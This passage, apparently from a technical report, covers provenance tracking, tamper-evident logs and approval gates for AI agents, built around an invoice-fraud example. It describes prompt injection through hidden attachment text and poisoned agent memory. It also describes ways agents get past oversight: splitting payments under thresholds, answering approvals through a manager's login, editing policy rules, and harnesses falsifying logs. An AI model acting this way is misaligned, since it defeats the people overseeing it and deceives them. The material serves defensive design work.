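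Souza and colleagues also built open-source software that captures these links in near real time. They tested it on a scientific workflow that ran across edge devices (computers next to the instruments), cloud services and high-performance computers. People could use the software to find out what led to an agent's decisions and what resulted from them. The test is good evidence that the approach works across quite different machines. It is weaker evidence that the approach would work between companies that don't trust each other, because the facilities in the test were cooperating and nobody was trying to hide anything.

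### The invoice as a provenance graph

An investigator who had such a graph for the invoice could start at the payment and work backwards:

1. The payment tool sent 48,000 euros. It used a payment order that contained the new account number.
2. A model call by the payments agent generated the payment order. The call used the clerk's instruction, the manager's approval and a summary from the invoice reader.
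3. A model call by the invoice reader generated the summary, using the text of the attachment.
4. The attachment-reading tool produced that text from a file that arrived by e-mail.
5. The file came from the sender of the e-mail, who is outside the company.

The trace in the previous section showed that a sub-agent had read an attachment before the payment. The graph also shows that the attachment's text went into the summary, which went into the call that wrote the payment order. If the graph has no path to the bank details that the company already had on file for the supplier, the agent probably never compared them with the new ones. But the path would also be missing if the agent did check the database and no software recorded it.

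The same route can expose prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an agent reads. Suppose the attachment contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to describe the new account as verified. The manager sees the account described as verified and approves the request, and the log shows a run with no errors. The investigator follows the graph to the file, extracts its text and finds the instruction.

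The investigator can then trace the file forward to every summary, message and payment that used it. This may matter more to the company than explaining the first payment, because the agent might have copied the false account number into the supplier's permanent record.

A company could also use provenance to check payments before the money leaves. Software could hold any payment whose account number came from an outside e-mail until somebody had confirmed the account number by telephone. Booth and colleagues had this kind of policy decision in mind when they proposed tracking data sources. The system must record the links during the run, because a graph that an engineer rebuilds the next day comes too late to stop the payment.

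### Where the trail breaks

The graph shows that a model call had the attachment as an input, but not that the attachment caused the decision. PROV makes this distinction too, since an activity may use one entity and generate another that isn't derived from it. For conventional software, an engineer can often read the code to see which inputs affect which outputs. But a language model takes in its whole prompt at once, and the graph doesn't show which sentences in it affected the output.

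The problem grows with the amount an agent reads. If an agent has thirty documents in its prompt when it writes a payment order, a graph that records every possible influence will link the order to all thirty. An automatic rule that blocks anything linked to an outside document might block almost everything the agent does.

Investigators can sometimes narrow the list. If the account number appears in only one of the thirty documents, that document is almost certainly the source. Searching for copied text won't find an instruction that changed the agent's behaviour without leaving words in the output. Rerunning the step can still help, but only if the company has the exact prompt and the same version of the model, and neither is certain months later.

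Links also break at the boundary between companies. As Parnes (2026) points out in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, if a software vendor hosts the agent, the vendor has the record of the agent's steps while the customer has the audit logs of its own systems. Parnes co-founded a security company and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but this split in the records follows from how hosted services work. An investigator needs both sets of records and an identifier that appears in each.

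Actions are harder to trace through longer chains of agents. The OpenID Foundation describes a customer's personal assistant that deals with a vendor's service agent, which deals with a delivery company's agent. It proposes OpenID Federation, one of its own standards, in which organisations publish signed information about themselves and rely on shared authorities to vouch for it. This could let the delivery company check who issued the credentials of the vendor's agent. But it would not give the delivery company the prompt or documents behind a request, and the vendor may have good commercial or privacy reasons to withhold them. The companies could instead exchange a reference that each can look up in its own records, and agree by contract when they must disclose the contents.

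Gaps can also occur inside one company. The Foundation suggests sending agents' traffic through a central gateway so that one component can observe every call. But its members found that monitoring tools can no longer observe the traffic when a connection switches to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous two-way communication. An agent that keeps a streaming connection open to a tool could therefore leave a gap in the graph in the middle of its run.

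An agent's long-term memory can make the inputs to an action hard to trace. Suppose the invoice reader saves a note in July that gives a false new account number for a supplier. In September another run reads the note and pays a second invoice to that account. The September graph goes back only as far as the note, so the false number appears to come from the company's own system. To connect the payment to the original input, the memory software has to store the source of each note, and the company has to keep the July record for as long as the note is in use. If the model later combines twenty notes into a single summary, the summary needs links to all twenty.

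### Provenance for media files and software builds

Older provenance schemes deal with finished files. Under C2PA, a standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, a photograph, video or other file carries a signed statement of how it was made and edited. SLSA, a framework for software security, calls for a statement identifying the build system that produced a program and the source code it used. Its higher levels require stronger protection against forging that statement.

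These schemes would cover parts of an agent's work. If a coding agent changes a program, SLSA provenance can link the released version to the changed source code, but it normally wouldn't identify the prompt or bug report that led to the change. A payment is harder to trace because it produces no file that can carry a provenance record to the recipient.

In-toto, another scheme for software builds, comes closer to what an agent workflow needs. The project owner signs a list of the steps in advance, naming who may carry out each one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its input and output files, identifying each by a cryptographic fingerprint that changes if the file does. A checker can then confirm that the authorized parties performed the steps and that nobody swapped a file between steps.

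Agents choose many of their own steps, so a company couldn't list them all beforehand. It could list the few that must always occur, such as a check against the supplier's stored bank details and a manager's approval, and let the agent choose the rest. Comparing fingerprints would show whether the payment tool received the same payment order the manager approved.

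## Making alteration and omission detectable

An investigator can rely on these records only if nobody has changed them since the run. In an ordinary log, an administrator can change the account number in one entry without leaving a trace. Cryptographers worked out in the 1990s how to make such changes detectable, and developers are now applying their methods to agents. These methods help much less with events that the software never recorded or recorded falsely.

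### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, a change to one digit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A company can therefore tell whether a file has changed by comparing its hash with one stored a year ago. But anyone can compute a hash, so the check fails if the person who changed the file could also replace the stored hash.

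A digital signature relies on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a matching public key, which the signer publishes. Software uses the private key to produce a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. Anyone who steals the private key can produce signatures that pass the same check.

Some signatures also have to remain trustworthy for years. If a log's signature method turns out to be weak, someone might eventually be able to forge an old entry. In a joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, but said the weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. A company that must keep signed records for a decade would be wise to use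 those standards now.

### A three-entry hash chain

In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous hash:

h(n) = H(entry n ‖ h(n − 1))

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value.

Suppose the manager in the invoice case approved a payment to the supplier's old account, and the agent then paid the new one. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

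| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice reader returns an account number ending in 4410 | start | 7c1e |
| 2 | Finance manager approves 48,000 euros to the account ending in 2093 | 7c1e | b05a |
| 3 | Payment tool sends 48,000 euros to the account ending in 4410 | b05a | 19f3 |

Someone who wants to hide the mismatch changes the account in entry 2 to 4410. A checker who recomputes that entry's hash now gets, say, e62d instead of b05a. If they also replace the stored hash with e62d, entry 2 passes, but the check fails at entry 3, which still lists b05a as the previous hash.

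The culprit can hide the change by putting e62d into entry 3 and recomputing that entry's hash. The whole chain is then consistent again, and the checker detects no error. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier, because the remaining chain is already valid.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) present an open-source library that uses such a chain, built with SHA-256 and starting from the value "GENESIS". They say that an auditor can recompute the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log. The hashes alone can't confirm this, because computing them requires no secret, so anyone who can write to the file could change the log and recompute the chain. Their wider design does allow for signatures and for timestamps from an outside service.

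More distinctively, Ojewale and colleagues put human decisions, such as approvals and temporary exemptions from a rule, in the same chain as technical events, each with its owner, reason and scope. Compliance staff can add these entries with a separate tool, without changing the application. The trail also covers the system's whole life, from training to changes in its configuration. In the invoice case, it could show that someone had changed the payments agent's instructions the week before, and who had approved the change. When work crosses company boundaries, a company could publish a signed reference to an entry, with a hash of the entry's content, so that a partner's auditor can check the link without seeing the content. The library shows that developers can add such a trail with little code, but Ojewale and colleagues leave the question of whether auditors find it useful to future research.

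### Stopping the owner from rebuilding the chain

A separate program can sign each entry with a key that the agent's software can't read. An attacker who takes over the agent can then recompute the hashes but not the signatures. The attacker could still send the signing program new false entries, so it should refuse to sign two different entries with the same serial number. These measures don't stop an administrator who also controls the signing program.

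Forward integrity limits the damage if an attacker steals the key. The logging program regularly computes a new key from the current one, using a function that nobody can reverse, and erases the old key. Someone who breaks in at noon finds only the noon key and can't recover the morning's keys, so they can't alter the morning's entries without detection. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, applied such keys to access logs, an idea they had first proposed in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, described a method that takes little computation and also prevents the intruder from reading the earlier entries.

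This protection assumes that the machine ran the logging procedure correctly until the break-in. Someone must also keep the first key to check the log, and whoever holds it can compute all the later keys. If the company holds the first key, it can rewrite the whole log.

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) makes the harsher assumption that whoever runs the log may be dishonest from the start. This fits a company that wants to change its own records after an expensive accident. In their design, the log's operator repeatedly issues signed hashes, each representing the entire log up to that point, and outside auditors collect them.

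In the invoice case, the company could send its latest hash to its accountants every hour. The hash is 32 bytes and reveals nothing about the payments. If the company rewrites entry 2 the next day, the rebuilt chain won't match the hash the accountants hold. The company can still rewrite entries added since the last hash it sent without being detected, so sending hashes more often leaves fewer entries open to tampering.

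Crosby and Wallach point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log, and that an operator could show different versions of it to different auditors. The auditors therefore have to compare the hashes they received, and at least one must be honest.

### Merkle trees

Checking a single entry in a long chain is slow. To connect it to the hash the accountants hold, an auditor has to go through every later entry, many of which may concern other customers. Crosby and Wallach estimated that proving that a random entry is in a chain of 80 million could require 800 MB of data.

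A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. With four entries, the software first hashes each one to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D to get CD, and AB and CD to get a single top hash. Changing any entry changes a hash at every level above it, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates with a similar four-record tree.

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry and the hashes A and CD. The auditor computes B from the entry, then AB, then the top hash, and compares the result with the copy held outside the company. The proof needs two hashes for four entries, and one more each time the log doubles in size. A million entries is about 2^20, so the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The prototype by Crosby and Wallach produced 3 KB proofs for its 80 million entries. The prototype can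 also prove that a new version of the log extends an older one without changing any of it.

Certificate Transparency already uses Merkle trees on a large scale, in public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. According to RFC Editor's *RFC 9162*, which specifies version 2.0 of the system, anyone can monitor these logs, and anyone who has a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later demand proof that the log contains it. If the log's operator can't supply that proof, that is evidence of misconduct.

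Outsiders can spot a suspicious certificate, but they couldn't spot a suspicious company payment, because payment details have to stay private. They could still detect a rewritten log if the company published its top hashes.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combined these methods in a prototype for agents. It intercepts each tool call and records eight things:

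- the action that the model proposed
- the rules that applied and their verdicts
- any human approval, including the text that the approver saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the documents and earlier results that fed into it
- the versions of the software involved
- any delegation from another agent

This covers most of the minimum record set out earlier. The recorder deliberately leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

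The log contains hashes and a few labels, such as the tool's name and the time, while the full content can stay encrypted elsewhere. Each event has its own key, so a company can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand. The recorder chains the events and groups every hundred into a Merkle tree. It then combines the tree's top hash with the result from the previous group and writes the resulting 32-byte value to a public blockchain, a shared database that no single company can rewrite.

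Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the design on a log of 10,000 synthetic events. They edited, deleted and swapped entries at ten positions, including the last two. They also created forks, in which a second version of the log departs from the original partway through. The table gives the share of cases the checker detected.

| Tampering | Ordinary log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
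|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swap entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The hash chain missed changes to the final entry, since no later entry contained its hash.

Forks are the most informative test, because a company that rebuilds its chain has in effect made a fork. The checker caught forks only when it had a copy of the hashes from outside the machine. The perfect scores for chains with Merkle trees also depend on the tamperer leaving the stored trees alone, which someone with full control of the machine would have no reason to do. These results all follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the code works.

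Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary log, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds, because the recorder had to close a group and sign a blockchain transaction. These delays are negligible for a payment tool that takes two seconds to respond. But a chain offers little protection by itself, because at 48 microseconds per entry someone could rebuild a million entries in under a minute.

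Writing to a blockchain would cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Few companies are likely to need either. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that a hash chain on write-once storage is enough for internal audits, and that companies with an agreed auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a transparency log. They see a case for a blockchain when two organisations are in a dispute and had not agreed on a neutral party beforehand.

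### Unaltered, complete and true

A log is unaltered if nobody has changed it since the software wrote it. It is complete if every relevant event has an entry, and true if the entries describe what happened. Cryptography secures only the first property.

In the invoice case, the agent's software might never log a first payment attempt that the rules blocked, and the hashes would still match the remaining entries. The software might also log an approval request as approved when it had timed out, and the signing program would sign that entry like any other.

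*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain can detect false logging by a coding agent's harness, the software that runs the model, calls its tools and writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to one harness, then made that harness falsify its own log during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

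Logs can also be incomplete without any dishonesty. Dai and colleagues ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and logged neither it nor the rejection. This fault and a similar one left gaps in the logs of 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, and nothing in those logs indicated the gaps.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second source. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, one AI model identified 49% of the altered logs and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another identified 85% but flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, identified 37% and wrongly flagged 10% of the originals.

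*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a more general limit. Two companies' agents could leave identical signed logs of three approved e-mails, even if one agent sent only those three and the other also sent a fourth without approval, which its software left out of the log. Someone who sees only the logs can't tell the companies apart, so they can't soundly conclude that either one approved every e-mail. Signatures don't help, because they are valid in both cases.

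If a company claims that a person approves every external e-mail its agent sends, one reliably documented exception is enough to refute the claim. To support it, an auditor needs evidence that no e-mails are missing from the agent's log, and the log itself can't provide that. Zhao and colleagues therefore want companies to specify in advance which policy and period a claim covers, which records would settle it, who writes them, and how to decide. If a necessary record is missing, the verdict would be "undecidable".

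### Recording at the tool

A log is more complete if the component that carries out an action also records it. A gateway in front of the payment tool can log every request it forwards, whatever the agent's software writes, but it will miss payments if the agent can reach the bank another way. The Agent Flight Recorder has the same weakness, and Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from its goals. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove to outsiders that the gateway was running unmodified software, but that wouldn't rule out every bypass.

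Dai and colleagues used software separate from their coding agents' harness to record everything that passed between harness and model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed. They then compared this record with the harness's own log. Items found only in the separate record pointed to omissions from the log, and items found only in the log pointed to inventions or edits.

The comparison caught all 28 falsified logs that had passed the hash check. In a later test, where the rules were fixed in advance and all outbound network traffic had to go through the logging software, it caught 64 of 66 alterations. On 84 genuine logs, the check for invented or edited items raised no false alarms, and the check for omissions correctly flagged 15 because SWE-agent had dropped tool calls.

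These are strong results, but the rules need careful setup. In an earlier test, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 genuine logs until Dai and colleagues added exceptions for harmless differences. The tasks were coding jobs of at most seven minutes, and the method assumes that whoever keeps the outside record is honest. Dai and colleagues could check that assumption for one set of runs, because the model's provider had kept its own copies of all 708 model calls, and every copy matched.

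Outside records can contain false information too. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the record of the model's traffic contained the false pass. The record of the programs that ran still showed the failure. In the invoice case, the equivalent would be to check the bank's actual response as well as what the agent was told about it.

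None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework, so a company that wants such a record has to add it.

### Sequence numbers and reconciliation

A gap in a log's serial numbers indicates a missing entry, but a dishonest company could avoid leaving a gap by having its software never number an action. Serial numbers work better when another system assigns them. If the authorisation server numbers every payment token it issues, an auditor can ask what happened to token 57 even if it doesn't appear in the agent's log. Deleting the end of a log leaves no gap, so it also helps to close each day with an entry that gives the total number of entries and to send that entry's hash to an outside party.

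For payments, the company can compare its log with its bank statement. If a payment appears only on the statement, either the log is incomplete or someone other than the agent made the payment. A payment that appears only in the log may have failed or never existed. If the amounts or account numbers differ, at least one record is wrong. Accountants have long checked books against bank statements, and the method needs no cryptography, only a transaction reference that appears in both records.

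In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent's signed log contains three e-mails, but the company's mail gateway shows four. The auditor can't be certain that the agent sent the fourth, because a person might have used the same account. If the agent had a separate identity, the auditor could tell whether it sent the e-mail.

Reconciliation can check a log only against what the other party knows. The bank can confirm the amount, the account and the time, but not whether the finance manager approved the payment or where the account number came from, so the approval system has to keep its own record of the approval. And if the account belongs to a fraudster, the bank's record and the company's log can still match in every detail.

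Rules on logging don't yet reflect these limits. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems but doesn't name the records needed to settle a particular claim. A draft on agent identity from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident records, but Zhao and colleagues note that its minimum fields omit details such as an e-mail's recipient. They propose that guidance ask companies to name a second writer for each type of consequential action. This would be a system outside the agent's control that keeps its own record, and companies would routinely compare the two records.

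This would probably help investigators more than requiring signatures alone, and it would cost little for some actions. If a company's agent pays invoices, the company's bank is already a second writer. If the agent deletes files on the company's own servers, the company may have to set up a second writer.

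## How an approval gate can be specified

In the trace of the invoice run, the approval gate comes too early. The finance manager's approval arrived at 09:47:22, before the agent called its model to write the payment order. The manager had approved only a description of the payment, and the model could still write an order for a different payment. In a better design, the agent writes the order first, and the payment tool runs exactly that order once the manager approves it.

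### Six steps and how they fail

| Step | In the invoice run | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | A rule finds that the payment exceeds 10,000 euros | The agent splits the invoice into five payments of 9,600 euros, and the rule misses them all |
| 2. Freeze | Software stores the finished payment order | The order leaves something open, such as an account number that the payment tool looks up later |
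| 3. Request | The approval system sends the order to a finance manager | The request goes to someone without authority, or a misleading summary hides the new account number |
| 4. Decide | The manager approves or refuses | The manager clicks without reading, or the agent answers through the manager's login |
| 5. Check | The payment tool compares its order with the approved one | The tool checks only that some approval exists |
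| 6. Execute or stop | The tool sends the payment or cancels it | A retry after a lost connection pays twice, or the agent finds another route after a refusal |

Freezing works only if the agent can't edit the stored copy and no model call comes between the approval and the payment. To change anything, the agent has to withdraw the request and submit a new one.

If the connection to the bank drops just after the tool sends an approved payment, the tool has no confirmation that the money moved, so it should check that order number with the bank before trying again. The approval system should also keep refusals on record and show them to the next approver, because an agent may resubmit a refused invoice with a small change until another manager approves it.

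### Four kinds of trigger

The rule in step 1 has to pick out which actions need approval, because few people could keep up with approving every step. SpruceID, a digital-identity company that sells an alternative, told NIST that asking a person to approve each interaction would be hard to scale. The rule can select actions by their type, the size or irreversibility of their effect, the sensitivity of the data, or how far they depart from the assigned task.

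Rules based on the type of action are the easiest to write. The company lists the tools that can pay, delete, publish or send something outside, and every call to one of them needs approval. But such a rule treats a 5-euro refund like a 48,000-euro payment, and it can't distinguish between the uses of a general tool such as a command line, which can do almost anything. The company also has to classify the tools itself. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting models to tools, lets suppliers attach annotations describing how a tool behaves, but says that the connecting software "MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted" unless they come from a trusted server.

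A threshold on size saves approvers a lot of work, but an agent can get under it by splitting a payment, even unintentionally. EU payment law addresses a similar problem. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) lets a bank skip checking a customer's identity for online payments of up to 30 euros, but only if earlier payments since the last check total no more than 100 euros, or number no more than five. A company could likewise require approval once an agent's payments to one supplier reach 10,000 euros in a week.

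Judging actions by their size in euros also misses some of the most harmful ones. Changing a supplier's stored bank details moves no money, but it redirects every later payment. The same EU regulation lets a bank skip the identity check for payees on a customer's trusted list, but requires one whenever the customer changes the list. It makes sense to require approval before an agent changes any bank details, whatever the amounts involved.

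Rules on sensitive data can cover actions that have no price, such as reading medical files. *Threshold based HITL in MCP*, a blog post on approvals for agents, suggests asking for approval before an agent reads highly sensitive data, either every time or after a few reads, and before it contacts an outside destination that isn't on an approved list. Someone has to label the data first, and anything made from the data has to carry the label too. If an agent summarises a medical file and e-mails the summary, a rule that covers only labelled files won't apply to the e-mail.

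The most general trigger for an approval gate is an action that departs from the agent's task. It can catch an agent that is supposed to pay invoices but starts opening personnel files, even if nobody wrote a rule about personnel files. But software needs a description of the task to compare the action with. It can make that comparison for "buy one of these two pairs of shoes for under 100 euros". For "sort out the problem with this supplier", another model would probably have to judge whether the action fits the task, and an instruction hidden in an attachment might fool both models.

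The best arrangement is probably to use fixed rules on an action's type, size and data as a minimum, and to let a detector of unusual behaviour add approval requests but never remove them. A false alarm then takes some of a manager's time and attention, and if the detector misses something, the company is no worse off than with the fixed rules alone.

### What the approver has to see

The manager may read the request on a phone, hours later, without having followed the run. SpruceID therefore says that requests for extra permission "must be self-contained and interpretable out of context". For the invoice, the screen should show:

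- the supplier's name, the full account number, the amount and the currency
- where each of these came from, with a warning if the account number differs from the one on file
- who started the task and which rule stopped it
- whether the company could get the money back
- the checks that have already run, including any that failed

Ordinary software should build this screen from the frozen order, because if the agent writes the summary, a prompt injection can change what the manager reads. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025 for purchases by agents, takes this precaution. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires the Trusted Surface, the screen on which a person gives consent, to be "non-agentic", which rules out any processing by a language model. The agent's explanation can still help the manager if it appears separately and is clearly labelled.

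Even with an accurate screen, someone still has to confirm a new account number by telephone, using a number the company already had.

### Who may approve, and what happens without an answer

The company has to specify which roles may approve which actions and up to what amount. The person who started the task shouldn't approve its payments, so the accounts clerk is excluded here. The approver needs a login that the agent can't use, or the agent may be able to approve its own request. SpruceID would also let another authorised agent answer requests for extra permission. That could be a useful additional check, but it would not be human approval.

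Two approvers make sense when one careless or dishonest person could cause a loss the company can't reverse, for example by approving a very large payment or a change to a supplier's bank details. Both should see the same frozen order. The second approval adds little if the second person just trusts the first, so it helps to give them different jobs. One could confirm that the goods arrived while the other calls the supplier.

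A gate needs two time limits. The first is how long a request may wait for an answer, which can be a day or more if the invoice isn't urgent. The second is how long an approval remains valid, which should usually be minutes, because the facts behind it can change.

If nobody answers in time, the payment should not go ahead. Otherwise the manager is only "on the loop", in IOSCO's terms, and the company doesn't have an approval gate. The system can pass the request to a deputy after an hour and close it after a day. It should record the closed request as expired, because a company with many expired requests has a different problem from one with many refusals. For a few actions, such as disconnecting a hacked server, waiting is more dangerous than acting. The company should decide in advance that the agent may take these actions without approval, and have someone review them afterwards.

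If a destructive action needs confirmation but the user's program can't display the request, Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, advises sending the program a clean refusal rather than letting the call hang or using an unsafe fallback.

### Tying the approval to the exact action

In the hash-chain example, the manager approved a payment to the account ending in 2093, but the agent paid the one ending in 4410. This can happen even when every component works as designed. If the approval system stores only "invoice payment: approved", the payment tool finds an approval for the invoice and sends the money.

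The approval system can prevent this by storing a hash of the frozen order. With invented four-character hashes, the two orders look like this:

H(order 3381 ‖ account ending 2093 ‖ 48,000.00 ‖ EUR) = 5d0a

H(order 3381 ‖ account ending 4410 ‖ 48,000.00 ‖ EUR) = c83e

The manager's approval covers the order with hash 5d0a. Just before paying, the tool hashes the order it is about to send, gets c83e and stops because the hashes don't match. The hash has to include the order number, because otherwise another invoice for the same sum would have the same hash and an old approval could match it. The approval system also has to sign the hash, the approver's name and the expiry time so that the agent can't forge an approval.

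Both programs must write the order the same way before hashing it. "48000" and "48,000.00" mean the same to a person but give unrelated hashes. To prevent this, the Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for online shopping that works with AP2, requires that all data in the common JSON format "MUST be canonicalized", or converted to one fixed format, under a published scheme.

The choice of fields to hash also matters. Including a time stamp that changes with every attempt will force new approvals for harmless retries, but if the hash covers too little, it can miss a harmful change. Suppose the order is "pay supplier 311" and the payment tool looks up the account number when it pays. Someone who changes the supplier's record after the approval can redirect the money without changing the hash. Software should therefore replace all such references with actual values before it freezes the order.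 Similarly, when a coding agent asks to run a script by name, the hash should cover the script's contents, since they may change before it runs.

Binding doesn't help if the account number was already false when the manager approved it.

### Dynamic linking, signed mandates and specific tokens

An EU regulation already requires banks to bind approvals in this way for many online payments. The customer sees and confirms the amount and the payee, and the bank receives a code valid only for that combination. Under Article 5 of the regulation, which calls this dynamic linking, "any change to the amount or the payee" invalidates the code.

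For a batch of payments, the code has to be specific to the total amount and the payees. Read literally, this would let someone move 20,000 euros from one payee in the batch to another, since neither the total nor the list of payees changes. A hash of the whole file would catch the change. But a batch may contain thousands of account numbers, a practical problem raised in a question to the European Banking Authority. Software can hash a file that long, but no manager will read it all, so the screen would have to pick out new payees, changed accounts and unusually large sums.

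Dynamic linking may not protect the invoice payment, though. The regulation lets banks skip these checks for payment systems that only businesses use, if the supervisor is satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. The duty also falls on the bank or other payment provider, so a company that wants its agents' payments bound to its managers' approvals has to arrange that itself.

AP2 covers purchases. The shop signs the contents of the basket, the Trusted Surface shows them to the buyer, and the buyer's approval becomes a signed "mandate" that contains a hash of the basket. The shop checks that the hash matches the basket before it completes the sale. A second mandate authorises the payment and contains the same hash.

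If the buyer will be away, they can sign an "open" mandate that sets limits. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists several, including limits on the payees, the amount, the total budget and the date. The agent later uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for a particular purchase, and the shop and payment provider check it against the limits. This is a good way to delegate, but it isn't an approval gate for the purchase, because the buyer hasn't seen that basket. The shop can bring the buyer back by returning an error for an unresolved limit.

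AP2 would need changes before it could protect the invoice payment. A payment mandate identifies the payee by an ID, a name and optionally a website. It has no field for the payee's bank account, so the switch from 2093 to 4410 could go undetected. The initial version supports payment methods such as cards, and support for bank transfers is planned. Work on AP2 will continue at the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

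An extension to OAuth, the token standard from the section on delegation, does include bank accounts. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell) gives the example of a request to pay 123.50 euros to "Merchant A" at a stated account number. The authorisation server shows these details to the person and, if they agree, issues a token for that payment. The server and the payment service enforce the consent together. In the invoice run, the company could replace the token for "up to 50,000 euros" with one for 48,000 euros to the account ending in 2093. But there is no standard way to compare two such requests, so the designers of each payment service have to define what counts as a change.

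The payment tool also needs a way to indicate to the agent which approval is missing. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), an early draft from a banker at Raiffeisen, proposes standard error messages for requests with insufficient details and structured ways to fix those requests.

### "Must" and "should" in the specifications

The Model Context Protocol covers all kinds of tools. Since July 2026, a tool has been able to respond to a call by requesting more input, such as a reply to "Delete 3 files?". The user's program gets the answer and sends the call again, along with the saved state that the tool supplied the first time. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) warns that an attacker could alter this state in transit. In Körbächer's example, the state records that the tool is at step 1 of deleting files a, b and c. The attacker changes it to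 step 2 and names a system file, so the tool skips the question and deletes that file instead.

A signature or similar protection on the state prevents this. But the answer itself is ordinary data from the user's program and doesn't prove that a person gave it. A company that needs such proof has to add it, for example by having the approver sign the request.

In technical specifications, MUST marks an absolute requirement, while developers may depart from a SHOULD or RECOMMENDED if they have a good reason. EU law uses "shall" for binding duties. The four specifications differ a good deal in what they require:

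| Specification | Showing the action | Tying the approval to it | Limiting reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU payment rule (European Commission) | Payment providers "shall" make the payer aware of the amount and payee | The code "shall" be specific to both | The code "shall be only accepted once" |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | The consent screen "MUST be non-agentic" | The shop "MUST" verify that the hash matches | The shortest workable expiry is "RECOMMENDED" for open mandates |
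| Rich Authorization Requests (Lodderstedt and colleagues) | The server "MUST" present all the requested permissions | The server "MUST" refuse unknown or malformed details | Ordinary token expiry |
| Model Context Protocol (Model Context Protocol) | Programs "SHOULD" show the tool's inputs to the user | State "SHOULD" include a digest of the main parameters, and tools "MUST" protect it if it affects authorisation | State "SHOULD" expire soon, and tools that need single use "MUST" enforce it |

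The Model Context Protocol recommends human involvement but doesn't require it. It says there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny tool calls, and that programs "SHOULD" ask for confirmation of sensitive operations. It also says that it doesn't mandate any particular way for users to interact with tools. A program that never asks anyone can therefore still conform. A lawmaker or customer who wants an approval gate would have to require one separately, because requiring conformity with the protocol wouldn't guarantee it.

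### Enforcing the gate outside the model

The easiest way to add a gate is to write "always ask a manager before paying more than 10,000 euros" in the agent's standing instructions. The model will probably follow it most of the time. But it may lose track of the instruction during a long run, fail to pass it on to a sub-agent, or follow a hidden instruction that contradicts it. If it does pay without asking, nothing stops the payment.

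A policy engine is a separate program that checks each tool request against written rules before the tool runs. It receives the tool's name, the arguments and facts such as the agent's identity, and returns a decision. TechTarget's *How governance as code controls AI agent risk* describes companies writing such rules in Rego, the language of the Open Policy Agent engine. The rules can allow a request, block it or send it to a person for review, and the engine can log each decision.

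In plain English, the rule for the invoice might be: "Allow a payment above 10,000 euros only with a signed approval from a finance manager who didn't start the task. The approval must be unexpired and unused, and its hash must match this payment order. Otherwise, refuse." The agent can't get around this rule by arguing, because the engine doesn't interpret the agent's arguments as language. Under AP2, which relies on the same principle, validation "MUST happen in deterministic code" even for participants that use a language model.

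SpruceID recommends policy languages such as Cedar, which let software analyse the rules in advance. A company could then check whether any combination of its rules would allow a large payment without approval. This would be hard to check by reading the rules if several departments had written two hundred of them.

Only the payment tool should hold the bank password, so that the agent can't bypass the engine. If the agent can edit the rules, it can remove the gate, which is a realistic worry for coding agents with access to the company's configuration files. The engine also can't detect that five payments of 9,600 euros add up to a large sum unless it receives the running total. If the engine crashes, the payment tool should refuse large payments until the engine is running again.

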